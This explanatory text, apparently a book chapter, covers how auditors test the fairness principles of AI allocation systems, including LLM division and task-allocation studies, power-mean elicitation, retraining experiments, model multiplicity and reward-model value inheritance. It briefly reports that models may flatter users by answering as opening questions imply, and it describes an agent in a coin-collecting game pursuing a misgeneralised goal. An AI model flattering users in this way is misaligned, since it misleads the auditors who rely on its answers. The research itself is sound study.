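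When people divide all the goods and a share's value is the sum of its items' values, an envy-free division is always proportional. If no share is worth more to you than your own, yours is worth at least the average. An envy-free division of indivisible goods may not exist, so researchers also use weaker standards. One of these, *envy-freeness up to one good*, requires only that any envy would disappear if someone removed a single item from the other person's share. Without the $38 diamond, the other pirate's share is worth $51, so this pair of pirates meets the standard.

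The study gave seven models the same cases that 150 people had seen, in the same order. The models were Phi-4 (2024), Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it (all 2025), and GPT-5.6-Terra (2026). Each model's answers matched the corresponding person's between 55% and 67% of the time. Phi-4, the smallest model, matched most often, and GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61% of the time. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, which is also when people agreed most with each other.

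People and models ranked the standards in the same broad order, with envy-freeness at the top, but the models applied them more strictly. Most models accepted envy-free shares significantly more often than people did and other shares less often. People accepted a share that met only one of the weaker standards about half the time, while the models with advanced reasoning almost never did. Han and colleagues warn that a model this strict, when negotiating for someone, could turn down a deal the person would gladly have taken.

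The results also depended on the question. In some cases the model was asked whether the share was acceptable, while in others it was offered a swap, and refusing counted as judging the share fair. The table shows the percentage of shares judged fair under each question.

| Respondent | "Is your share acceptable?" | Keep it or swap |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 63% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 30% | 26% |
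| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |

Asking whether a share is acceptable may not measure the same thing as offering a swap, since someone can think a share is fair and still want a better one. Written reasoning from three of the models supports this. Their answers to the swap question mostly discussed only the model's own gain, unless the division was envy-free. They cited proportionality or envy-freeness more often when the question was whether the share was acceptable and the prompt showed how all the items were divided.

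The swaps also showed how much weight respondents gave to others. When the prompt included the other pirates' valuations, every model took more than 80% of the swaps that benefited both sides, while people took less than half. But many people also accepted swaps that helped another pirate and left them worse off, which the models almost never did.

After fine-tuning on the human answers, Phi-4 improved on the question about acceptability by giving the most common human answer instead of distinguishing between fair and unfair divisions. Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap question fell by more than 40% after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues think the available data sets are too small and do not rule out better results with more data.

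Other studies make the model an outside planner. In the NeurIPS paper *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) found that four models from 2024 rarely proposed divisions that made people equally well off, though human participants often did. When choosing from a menu, however, two of the models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently picked equal divisions. Han and colleagues group the 2026 AAAI paper *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* with these planner studies.

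### Allocating over many rounds

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, gave 20 models the role of a small town's mayor. The mayor assigns maths problems and research questions to 12 members of a team, who are themselves smaller language models. Each member earns a commission for every task it receives, whether or not it succeeds. If a member fails, the mayor can give the task to someone else. There are 63 simulations of 50 tasks each, and a simulation lasts about 100 rounds. After each assignment, the mayor sees every member's record and two measures for the whole team:

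fairness = 1 − Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each member has received

return = number of correct answers / computing cost

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 when all shares are equal. The benchmark's score is fairness multiplied by return. The researchers also ran four simple rules for comparison. The table shows three of these rules and some of the models.

| Allocator | Released | Fairness | Return | Score |
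|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | – | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: members with the highest return | – | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | March 2025 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 |
| Rule: random assignment | – | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.483 | 61.65 | 27.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 0.525 | 48.20 | 24.20 |
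| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 0.619 | 34.93 | 22.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 0.444 | 46.79 | 18.66 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | August 2025 | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

The other 13 models, which also came out between March and September 2025, were DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2, Hunyuan-TurboS, GPT-4o, GPT-5-chat, o3, o4-mini, GLM-4.5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of Qwen3.

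Random assignment scored higher than 15 of the 20 models. That ranking depends on how the score is defined, which is itself a moral choice. The score multiplies fairness by return, so doubling one makes up for halving the other. A town with a fairness of 0.25 and a return of 120 therefore gets the same score as one with 0.75 and 40. Someone who cared more about equality might square the fairness figure first. Judging by the study's averages, random assignment would then beat all 20 models. If the return were squared instead, almost all of the models would beat random assignment.

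The two highest scores went to the rule that put equal shares first and the rule based only on return, even though Shi and colleagues chose multiplication so that no allocator could score well by pursuing one goal at the complete expense of the other. The fourth rule, a compromise that spread tasks among the six members with the best returns, scored 17.01, lower than every model.

In the benchmark, the Gini coefficient measures how unequally tasks are shared among members, while the return measures how cheaply the town gets correct answers. Their product would be easier to interpret if both parts measured the same thing. For example, average income multiplied by (1 − Gini coefficient of income) is a generalised Gini welfare function, which is a weighted sum of people's incomes. With 12 people, the relative weights are 23 for the poorest, 21 for the next and so on down to 1 for the richest.

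The July 2026 version of *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* repeats the conclusion that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation by default. All 20 models did distribute tasks less equally than random assignment would, but the best return any of them achieved was 69.46, little more than half that of the return-only rule. Grok 4 accepted much more inequality than random assignment for a return only about 3% higher, which a competent utilitarian would not do.

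Mistaken estimates of members' productivity explain part of this. At the start, the mayor sees each member's scores on standard tests. Members with high scores do not necessarily give high returns, because larger models cost more to run. Grok 4's assignments had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the initial scores but only 0.26 with members' actual returns. GPT-5's assignments also followed the initial scores closely. These models may have produced unequal shares because of such errors, just as a caseworker who underestimates a group's gains can seem prejudiced against it.

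"Utilitarian" is also a loose description, because the return measures what the town gains, and the benchmark has no measure of how much a member gains from a task. If every commission were worth the same, the members' total gain would depend only on the number of assignments, not on who received them.

The mayor's instructions say to allocate work "fairly and efficiently". Adding to them either promises of rewards for equal shares or threats of penalties for unequal ones raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across the ten models tested. The return fell by about 7 points with the promises and about 6 with the threats.

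### Searching for p

An auditor could avoid labels such as "utilitarian" by estimating the parameter p of a power mean. In the short AAMAS conference paper *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026) estimate p by asking a series of questions, choosing each one based on the previous answers. They average losses instead of welfare, so their scale is the reverse of the usual one. At p = 1 only the total loss matters, and the largest loss gets more weight as p rises towards infinity.

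Suppose a disaster threatens two regions of equal size. In the first option, one region loses 8 and the other loses nothing. In the second, both lose x. The power mean of the first option is

8 × (1/2)^(1/p)

which rises from 4 at p = 1 to 8 as p approaches infinity. The search then goes as follows.

1. Set x to 6, halfway between 4 and 8. A decision-maker with a p of about 2.4 would be indifferent between the options.
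2. Suppose the model prefers that both regions lose 6. Its p must then be above 2.4.
3. Set x to 7, where the point of indifference is about 5.2. If the model now prefers the concentrated loss, its p is between 2.4 and 5.2.
4. Set x to 6.5, where the point of indifference is about 3.3, and continue until the remaining range is too narrow to matter.

The researchers judge whether a range of p is too narrow to matter by the largest difference in the power mean that two values in it could produce, not by the width of the range. Raising p from 1 to 2 increases the power mean of the first option by 1.66, but raising it from 20 to 2,000 adds only 0.27. Because each answer removes about half of the remaining range, the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. In the experiments, the search took ten questions or fewer on average and never more than 25.

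Becquey and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Scout, all released between December 2024 and April 2025. In a disaster relief scenario, every model measured as roughly utilitarian when the search started at p = 1, but they tended to measure as more egalitarian when it started at infinity. A decision-maker with a fixed p would produce the same result from either starting point.

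Becquey and colleagues suggest that the models may be sycophantic, giving the answers that the opening questions imply the user wants. The binary search may also contribute, because it never returns to a range it has ruled out, so one unreliable early answer can permanently exclude the right value. The researchers propose mixing in random dilemmas to weaken the influence of the opening questions. An auditor should at least search from both ends, repeat some early questions later, and report no single p if the answers disagree.

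### Utilitarian, egalitarian or random

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models 208 cases in which two medically defensible actions conflicted. The models favoured equal distribution of resources over priority for greater need. They leaned towards justice when a committee was deciding, but shifted towards the patient's benefit or autonomy when clinicians or the patient were deciding.

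The studies gave the models very different things to decide.

| Study | How the recipients differed | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Dickerson and colleagues | Age, drinking, health, dependents | Chose a patient and rarely flipped a coin |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Past behaviour only | Usually chose at random |
| Shi and colleagues | Ability and running cost | Gave some members far more tasks |
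| Zhao and colleagues | Medical need, among other things | Favoured equal shares |
| Han and colleagues | Value of the model's own share and of others' | Held out for envy-free shares |

The two kidney studies may conflict less than they seem to. When Patient B has stopped smoking and would benefit as much from the kidney as Patient A, a utilitarian has no reason to prefer either patient, and neither does a prioritarian if the two are equally badly off. Choosing at random is consistent with both views. It is evidence that a model isn't allocating by desert, but it does not show that the model is egalitarian. In the earlier study, the patients differed in ways that plausibly affect how much good a kidney would do. Hosseini and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that models decide readily when patients differ in ways people commonly accept as relevant.

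Hosseini and colleagues' hip replacement cases provide a little further evidence for this. In these cases, smoking does not cause the illness but makes surgery riskier. The models chose the non-smoker in 23% of those trials, compared with 16% for kidneys and 12% for lung cancer treatment. However, a few models account for the increase, and it isn't statistically significant.

The two studies also tested different models, except for Llama 3.3, so newer models might be more willing to choose at random. Giving the 2026 models the older pairs of patients would help settle this.

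The prompts also steer the models towards different principles. The town's mayor runs a large project and receives a report on its return after every assignment, so attention to efficiency is part of the job. In the rare-disease cases where the researchers could identify a decision-maker, it was a committee about 60% of the time. The models favoured justice most when a committee was deciding, so a different mix of cases might have weakened the overall result.

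Both kidney studies and some of the mayors' behaviour are consistent with a model that uses differences in expected benefit when it finds them and otherwise treats people equally. The rare-disease study doesn't fit this pattern, because models favoured equal shares even though needs differed. Auditors would do better to report the conditions along with the result, because "chooses at random between patients with equal prospects" is more useful to a hospital than "egalitarian".

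### Checks on the answers

Some apparent preferences disappear when the auditor reorders the patients or the questions. When Dickerson and colleagues swapped the descriptions of the two patients in each pair, Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference changed in 36% of the pairs. Shuffling the order of the pairs changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's preference in 43% of them. No reordering changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences. Nearly all the changes occurred in pairs where the two patients had different numbers of dependents.

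When the researchers also removed earlier questions and answers from the conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had put drinking before age, put age first. When a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same state of health, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever appeared as Patient A. An auditor who never swapped the patients could have mistaken this for a moral principle. Auditors should therefore present each pair in both orders, in fresh conversations, and count an answer as a preference only if the model chooses the same person both times.

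The share of random choices in the responsibility study also depended partly on whether the questions were asked together. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question separately, it fell from 83% to 64%. They regard their findings as unchanged, and random choice was still the most common answer, but nearly a fifth of the choices changed.

Rewording a test case can show what a model's answer means. Hosseini and colleagues tried four labels for the third option with five of the models. The models took it in 79.3% of trials when it was "decide randomly", 73.5% for "flip a coin", 77.8% for "leave it to chance" and 59.1% for "decline to choose". The lower rate for "decline to choose" suggests that equal chances have some appeal of their own. But the models still declined in most trials, so part of the appeal may be avoiding the choice. Han and colleagues found that asking whether a share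 was "fair" instead of "acceptable" lowered approval across models.

The answer format also matters. GPT-4o looked egalitarian when it chose from a menu of divisions, but not when it proposed its own. Answer length can matter too. Shi and colleagues report that models become more utilitarian when they have to explain each assignment in one sentence. In their detailed results for nine models, this requirement increased inequality for eight but raised the town's return for only five. It is safest to test the format that the real system will use.

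Enough repeated runs show how stable an answer is. If a model gives an unusual answer 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that it won't appear in ten runs and about a 5% chance that it won't appear in 60. Many runs of one model are evidence about only that model, so Hosseini and colleagues base their main comparisons on averages for each configuration. This keeps ten nearly identical answers from counting as ten independent observations.

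Auditors should also run the model at more than one *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is. When two patients differed only in their number of dependents, GPT-4o always chose the patient with one dependent at temperatures of 0 and 2, but always chose the patient with two at a temperature of 1. Added randomness is unlikely to reverse a unanimous choice and then reverse it back, so the runs probably differed in some other way. An auditor who sees this pattern should look for the cause before reporting either preference.

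Finally, the auditor should compare the principle a model states with the choices it makes. In the responsibility study, the models rated it unfair to decide by behaviour, and their choices were consistent with that rating. The researchers also examined written explanations from five models. In 279 trials, a model rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose at random. In 97% of those trials, the explanation acknowledged the responsibility and appealed to fairness. But the researchers classified the explanations by keyword search, and the reasons given with a choice may justify it without having caused it. The main experiment also collected the choice and the ratings in the same prompt, so one could have influenced the other.

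Auditors learn more by asking for the principle in one conversation and posing the cases in another, using cases where following the principle means giving up something else of value. If a model's stated principle is that the worst off should come first regardless of benefit, the auditor can pose the version of the six-applicant case in which A would not benefit from a place, and check whether A still gets one.

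## Separating the effect of the objective from the effect of the data

An auditor can use test cases to find out which principle a policy follows, but not where the principle came from. Suppose a cash transfer policy gives many of its places to very poor households. The designers may have chosen an objective that favours these households, or the training data may come from villages where transfers benefited the poor most. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor needs a retraining experiment, in which engineers train the policy again after changing only the objective or only the data.

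The objective can greatly affect a policy's moral character, but the size of that effect depends on the data, the training method and which other objective the auditor compares it with.

### Two objectives and two datasets

In the simplest useful design, engineers train four versions of the policy, one for each combination of two objectives and two datasets. They keep everything else the same, including the training method and the number of places. The auditor then gives all four versions the same applicants and measures one outcome, chosen in advance. If the applicants differed, a difference between versions might only reflect who had applied.

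In this invented case, the outcome is the share of places that go to the poorest quarter of applicants.

| Training data | Objective: total benefit | Objective: sum of logarithms | Effect of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the north | 20% | 45% | +25 points |
| Records from the south | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| Effect of the data | +10 points | +15 points | |

On average, changing the objective adds 27.5 points and changing the data adds 12.5. The *interaction* is the amount by which one effect depends on the other:

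(60 − 30) − (45 − 20) = 5 points

The percentage of the result attributed to the objective depends on whether the engineers change the objective or the data first. Changing both raises the share from 20% to 60%, a total of 40 points. If the engineers change the objective first, it contributes 25 of the 40 points, or 62.5%. If they change the data first, the objective contributes 30 points, or 75%. The difference is the 5 points that appear only when both change. An auditor could split those points equally and report 68.75%, but the equal split would be a convention that the results don't determine.

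The interaction also depends on the scale. The objective has a larger effect with the southern records when measured in percentage points, but a smaller effect when measured as a ratio, because it multiplies the poorest quarter's share by 2 with the southern records and by 2.25 with the northern records. The data would also have seemed less important if the two datasets had been more alike. It is therefore better to publish all four figures than any single percentage.

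Training also involves chance. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a neural network's initial settings and the order in which it receives examples. Engineers should train each version with several seeds. Suppose they use five seeds for each of the four versions, and the results for each version have a standard deviation of 4 points. The standard error is then about 1.8 points for the average effect of the objective and about 3.6 points for the interaction. The 27.5-point effect is far larger than chance would produce, but an interaction of 5 points could easily be noise. Reducing the interaction's standard error to 2 points would take 16 seeds per version.

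Many studies fill in only part of such a table. For example, the hospital study that replaced spending with illness as the target variable measured the effect of that change on one set of patients.

### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, tested two objectives in six simulated environments. They used reinforcement learning to train both a planner that sets income taxes and the four or ten simulated workers who pay them. The workers move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses. A house earns between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Coins raise a worker's utility and labour lowers it. Each simulation lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year the planner sets a rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end of the year every worker receives an equal share of the revenue.

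The planner maximised one of two formulas:

welfare = the sum of each worker's utility × a weight proportional to 1 / income

welfare = equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is 1 − Gini coefficient × n / (n − 1), where n is the number of workers. Zheng and colleagues call the income-weighted formula utilitarian, but it is closer to prioritarianism because a worker with a quarter of another's income gets four times the weight.

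The product of equality and productivity is also a weighted sum. With four workers, multiplying it out gives

welfare = 2/3 × (3 × poorest worker's coins + 2 × second poorest's + 1 × third poorest's + 0 × richest's)

An extra coin for the richest worker therefore adds nothing. This formula also leaves out how hard people work, whereas the income-weighted one counts labour against welfare. The two objectives differ both in whose welfare they favour and in what they count as welfare, so swapping one for the other cannot separate the effects of those differences.

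With four workers, the learned taxes were similar under both objectives. Rates were highest on incomes between 39 and 160 coins and lowest in the brackets on either side, so the taxes were neither progressive nor regressive. With ten workers, the two objectives produced different taxes, and rates were lower overall when the planner maximised equality times productivity. This is an interaction like the one in the invented table. An auditor who tested only the smaller economy could have concluded that the choice of objective hardly mattered.

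The researchers also scored some standard tax systems, including a version of the 2018 US federal income tax and a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. On the income-weighted objective, the Saez tax always beat the US tax. On equality times productivity, the US tax often scored higher, especially with ten workers, even though the researchers had tuned the Saez formula to each objective. The learned taxes scored highest on both objectives. In the four-worker economy, they beat the Saez tax by 8% on the income-weighted objective and by 12% on equality times productivity.

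The environment could change the taxes as much as the objective did. In four of the environments, water divides the map into a half with wood and stone and a half with only stone. The researchers varied which of the ten workers started in the richer half and kept the planner's objective fixed at equality times productivity. When the two most skilled workers started there, the planner taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When those two started in the poorer half, it taxed the higher incomes at higher rates than the lower ones. Both tax schedules came from the same objective, but someone who saw only the schedules might conclude that one government favoured high earners and the other did not.

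A learned policy also depends on how people behave during training. Democratic AI's vote-winning rule treated the richest player differently when trained with rational players. In the simulated economy, a standard regression gave an elasticity of income of about 0.87, but the Saez formula worked best with a value of about 3. Much of the gap arose because skilled workers who faced higher taxes bought fewer materials from poorer workers, which the formula leaves out. An auditor who used 0.87 to infer welfare weights from these taxes could get them badly wrong.

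### The training method

Iradukunda, Élégbédé and Gaba (2026), in *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning*, kept the objective and environment the same and changed how the software learned. A simulated base station sends data to three users, and at each step chooses a power of 0, 1, 2 or 3 watts for each. The strength of each user's channel varies at random, in the same way for all three. The reward has no fairness term:

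reward = total data rate − 0.1 × total power

The researchers measured fairness with Jain's index, which is 1 when everyone gets the same data rate and 1/3 when one of three users gets everything:

index = (sum of rates)² / (number of users × sum of squared rates)

The table gives averages over ten seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Total data rate | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
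| Deep Q-network | 2.719 (0.939) | 0.738 (0.194) |
| Q-learning with a lookup table | 3.096 (0.039) | 0.817 (0.006) |
| Neural contextual bandit | 4.008 (0.017) | 0.920 (0.002) |
| No learning, 2 watts each | 3.067 (0.015) | 0.910 (0.002) |

A deep Q-network estimates the long-term value of each choice. A contextual bandit estimates only the immediate reward, which is all that matters here because the base station's choices don't affect later channels. The Q-network was less fair, but it was also worse at its own objective, so its low fairness index reflects poor learning more than a different principle. The user who lost out also changed from seed to seed, so an auditor with a single trained copy might have reported a bias against a particular user that another copy would not show.

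The bandit's index is high because power was not scarce, so it could treat people equally. The station has no limit on total power, and even on the weakest channel a third watt adds about 0.115 to the data rate, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for using it. The best policy is therefore to give everyone full power, and the bandit's energy use shows that it did almost exactly that.

Iradukunda and colleagues then changed how the channels varied and let the users' signals interfere with one another. This reversed the order, with the Q-network's index at 0.592 and the bandit's at 0.333, the lowest possible for three users, although the bandit still achieved the higher data rate. But the researchers calculated the index at each step and then averaged it. The bandit's data rate and energy use match those of a policy that gives full power to whoever has the strongest channel at each step. Since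 all three channels vary in the same way, each user would get full power about a third of the time. Such a policy is as unequal as possible at any one step but almost perfectly equal over a long period, so the auditor has to decide over what period to measure equality.

### Learning from past decisions

When engineers train a policy to reproduce past decisions, the objective rewards only agreement with those decisions, so any preference for one kind of applicant comes from the data. A well-known early example is the program that screened applicants to St George's Hospital Medical School in London. Its developer hoped to save staff work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. A 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, reports that the program discriminated against women and people with non-European names. Each year, the school may have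 refused interviews to as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants purely because of their sex or race. Applying such a bias consistently can make it worse for applicants, because they lose the chance of reaching a fairer selector.

Engineers can train on outcomes instead, but an employer only sees outcomes for the applicants it selects. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compared ways of choosing applicants to interview. Conventional supervised learning, which predicts success from past examples, improved the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Their share of those selected fell from 10% to about 2%, according to IndustryWeek's *Design of hiring algorithms impacts diversity*. Another algorithm gave a bonus to applicants whose predicted success was less certain, often because the training data included few people like them. It raised the share to 23%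 and also improved the hiring rate, although it was not programmed to favour minorities.

The algorithms had the same aim, so their results differed because of the method, partly because it changed which data the firm would collect. An auditor who retrains a policy of this kind needs to let it gather its own data, because replaying a fixed dataset would remove this effect. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm learns more about a group, so it is not a lasting commitment to diversity.

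### Equally accurate models that choose different people

Even one objective and one dataset can produce many models that are about equally accurate but select different people. Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. Suppose ten people apply for five places, six of them are qualified, and a model selects four qualified people and one unqualified person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six and four ways to choose one of the others, so 60 lists would score the same under an objective that only counts how many qualified people are selected.

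Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, studied this with a public, partly synthetic version of the hospital data that had revealed the problem with predicting spending. They counted a patient as qualified if that patient would have at least a set number of chronic illnesses the following year. They then produced many models by varying the features, the sample of patients, the order of the data or the network's internal settings, and kept those with nearly the same error.

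Any two of these models gave about 95% of patients the same outcome. In a programme with 250 places for 1,000 patients, switching models would replace about 25 of the people selected. Whether those 25 are selected would depend on a technical choice unrelated to their health.

The similarities between the models may matter more. Two lists drawn at random from all the equally good ones would agree on only about 75% of patients, though this comparison is a little hard on the models, since finding many of those lists would require knowing in advance who would fall ill. Depending on how the researchers varied the models, between 10% and 30% of qualified patients got no place under any of them. Jain and colleagues attribute this partly to biases in the records, which can lead every model to give some qualified people low scores, and partly to always taking the highest scores. An auditor who changed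 only the seed would miss both causes.

The institution could also have collected a different sample of training data. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) considers the models that the same procedure would produce from different samples, whether or not they are equally accurate. An auditor can approximate this set of models by retraining on random resamples of the records, and then list the people whose outcomes change.

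### Goals that come apart in new conditions

A policy can perform well in training for the wrong reason. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a video game in which an agent receives a reward only when it collects a coin. In training, collecting the coin and reaching the end of the level nearly always went together, and the agent learned to go to the end of the level, an example of *goal misgeneralisation*. The objective was correct, but the training data hardly distinguished the two goals.

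An allocation policy could fail in the same way. If nearly all the poorest households in the training villages had dirt floors, a policy could learn to favour dirt floors and then overlook poor families in a city where every flat has a concrete floor. Retraining on the same villages with more random seeds might never expose this flaw. The auditor needs test cases that separate poverty from dirt floors, such as a destitute family with a concrete floor.

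Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran such tests on a large scale, though only in simple mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Most of the agents were then trained on a second object, which in a few cases was the same as the first. Finally, the researchers had each agent choose between the two objects in every one of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that the agents had never seen.

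The training objective did not determine these choices, but they were fairly consistent. The researchers scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Agents generally followed shape more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted through the second, even for features that the second object lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could greatly change the final preferences. A policy may therefore still favour something that an abandoned objective rewarded, so an auditor should ask for the whole training history, not just the latest objective.

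*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive training that approximately maximises expected value, but not training that approximately minimises the largest expected regret. *Regret* is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a given case. Suppose 1% of training cases separate the right goal from the wrong one, and a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses one point in each of them. The average loss is only 0.01, so training that maximises the average may leave the mistake in place, but the regret in those cases is a full point. In the paper's experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted misgeneralisation better, though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. They also can't help with cases that training never generates.

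### Values inherited from pretraining

Language models add another factor, *pretraining*, in which developers first train a base model on a huge body of text. All later training builds on that model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied *reward models*, which developers train on people's comparisons of answers and then use to score a language model's answers during its training. A reward model usually starts as a copy of an existing language model.

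The researchers had ten reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score one-word answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

They then trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2, both released in 2024, using the same data and settings. The difference narrowed early in training but remained after the full set of about 77,000 comparisons. With another dataset, reducing the difference substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and even then models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

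Scoring single words is very different from allocating kidneys, and the study did not test whether these leanings affect who gets a scarce good. But it exposes a gap in the two-by-two design. If all four versions start from the same base model, comparing them cannot reveal what that model contributes to all of them. Adding a second base model would require eight versions.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied the later stages of training in Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning on example answers influenced the models' positions most. On immigration, a small Llama model became much more neutral after training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and more supportive after training on Alpaca, a synthetic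 dataset. Developers use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach values. Further training on standard preference data changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions.

The researchers therefore created preference data that paired an answer supporting a position with one opposing it. They marked the supportive answers as better in one version of the data and the opposing answers as better in another, then trained the small Llama model on each version with three algorithms (DPO, SimPO and PPO). When the supportive answers were marked as better, the average probability of a supportive answer on immigration shifted by 0.53 with DPO, by 0.15 with SimPO and not at all with PPO. PPO penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, and a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. This penalty is a term in the formula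 that training optimises, so it could count as part of the objective or part of the method. An auditor should report exactly which terms and settings changed, because "objective" and "algorithm" are not precise enough.

### When retraining is impossible

Retraining may be too expensive, or the developer may no longer have the data. An auditor with a single trained policy has only one cell of the two-by-two table and cannot calculate the other three from it.

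The final step of a policy is often easy to change. If a model predicts each applicant's benefit and a separate rule ranks the applicants, the auditor can keep the predictions and rerank people by total benefit, by the sum of logarithms or by need. Comparing the rankings shows how much the ranking objective matters, but not how another objective would have changed the model's predictions. The auditor can also score existing policies under several objectives, as Zheng and colleagues did with the US tax. A high score shows that a policy serves an objective well, but it doesn't show that the objective produced the policy.

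Sometimes a developer has already run part of the experiment. Christian and colleagues cite two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one from Gemma and one from Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version favored variants of "Freedom". Released models usually differ in several ways, so the auditor has to check what else changed.

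Copies of a model saved at different points in training can show when a preference appeared. Bhatia and colleagues found that the small Llama model's move towards neutrality on immigration was almost complete after 9% of its fine-tuning on WildChat. That points to a stage of training, but not to the examples responsible.

If the auditor can read the probabilities that two language models give to each possible answer, a formula from Christian and colleagues picks out the differences that matter most:

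score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is an answer's probability under one model and q its probability under the other. If a base model chooses "flip a coin" between two patients 10% of the time and its fine-tuned version chooses it 50% of the time, the score is about 0.48. A thousandfold rise from one in a billion to one in a million scores almost nothing, because neither model would give that answer in practice. Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version shows the combined effect of all the later training, but does not separate the effect of the objective from the effect of the data.

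An auditor who knows the training recipe could also train a smaller replica and run the full two-by-two experiment on it, but the results may not carry over to the original. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of different sizes, the gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally grew with model size, so a small replica could understate what the full-sized system inherited.

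## Choosing the standard, getting access and reporting the result

An auditor may show that a policy puts urgent patients ahead of nearby ones, and even that this priority came from the objective and not the data. To judge whether the priority is right, the auditor needs a standard, and the choice of standard can decide the verdict. For example, PROGRESA's 1999 ranking served its stated aim of finding poor households, but it gave indigenous households a lower implied weight than surveyed residents thought they should have.

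### Five possible standards

The designers' stated aim is the least controversial standard, because an institution can hardly object to being held to its own promises. But the aim may be so vague that any policy would meet it, or it may be a bad one, such as cutting an insurer's costs in ways that harm the sickest patients.

The law binds public bodies whether or not they agree with it, and it may give people a remedy. But a lawful policy can still be unjust, and the law rarely specifies how much each goal should count. US organ allocation, for example, must follow a federal regulation called the Final Rule. Valapour and colleagues list its goals as improving access to transplants, avoiding futile ones, placing organs efficiently and reducing the role of geography as far as possible. Someone could argue that very different weights serve all four.

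Public preferences have democratic authority, especially when the public pays for the good or donates it. The main objection, also raised against Democratic AI, is that a majority can mistreat a minority. Many people also have no settled view on questions they have never had to consider, so their answers may depend on how a survey words the questions.

The people affected by a policy know things that its designers miss, and they bear the consequences, but their interests conflict. If a lung policy gives more weight to distance, it helps patients near donor hospitals at the expense of those far away, and consulting both groups does not settle whose claim is stronger. Consultation can also miss people who never reached the waiting list. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US organ allocation, points out that patients may join more than one list, which benefits those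 who can afford to relocate.

A policy can be lawful, popular and faithful to its aim and still be wrong under a moral theory. But informed people disagree about which theory is correct, so an auditor who picks one may only be replacing the institution's judgement with their own. A theory can also fail to account for whether participants gain enough to stay in a scheme. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so every region could gain. But a utilitarian policy that treats all patients equally may take so many organs from regions with a large supply that those regions would do better on their own.

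The law is the minimum standard for any public body. Beyond that, an auditor can use the stated aim to check whether the institution did what it promised, and the other three standards to check whether the promise was a good one. The auditor should normally report both checks, and should name the standards before calculating the results, because it is otherwise too easy to choose the standard that gives the preferred verdict.

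### How the US transplant network weighted lungs

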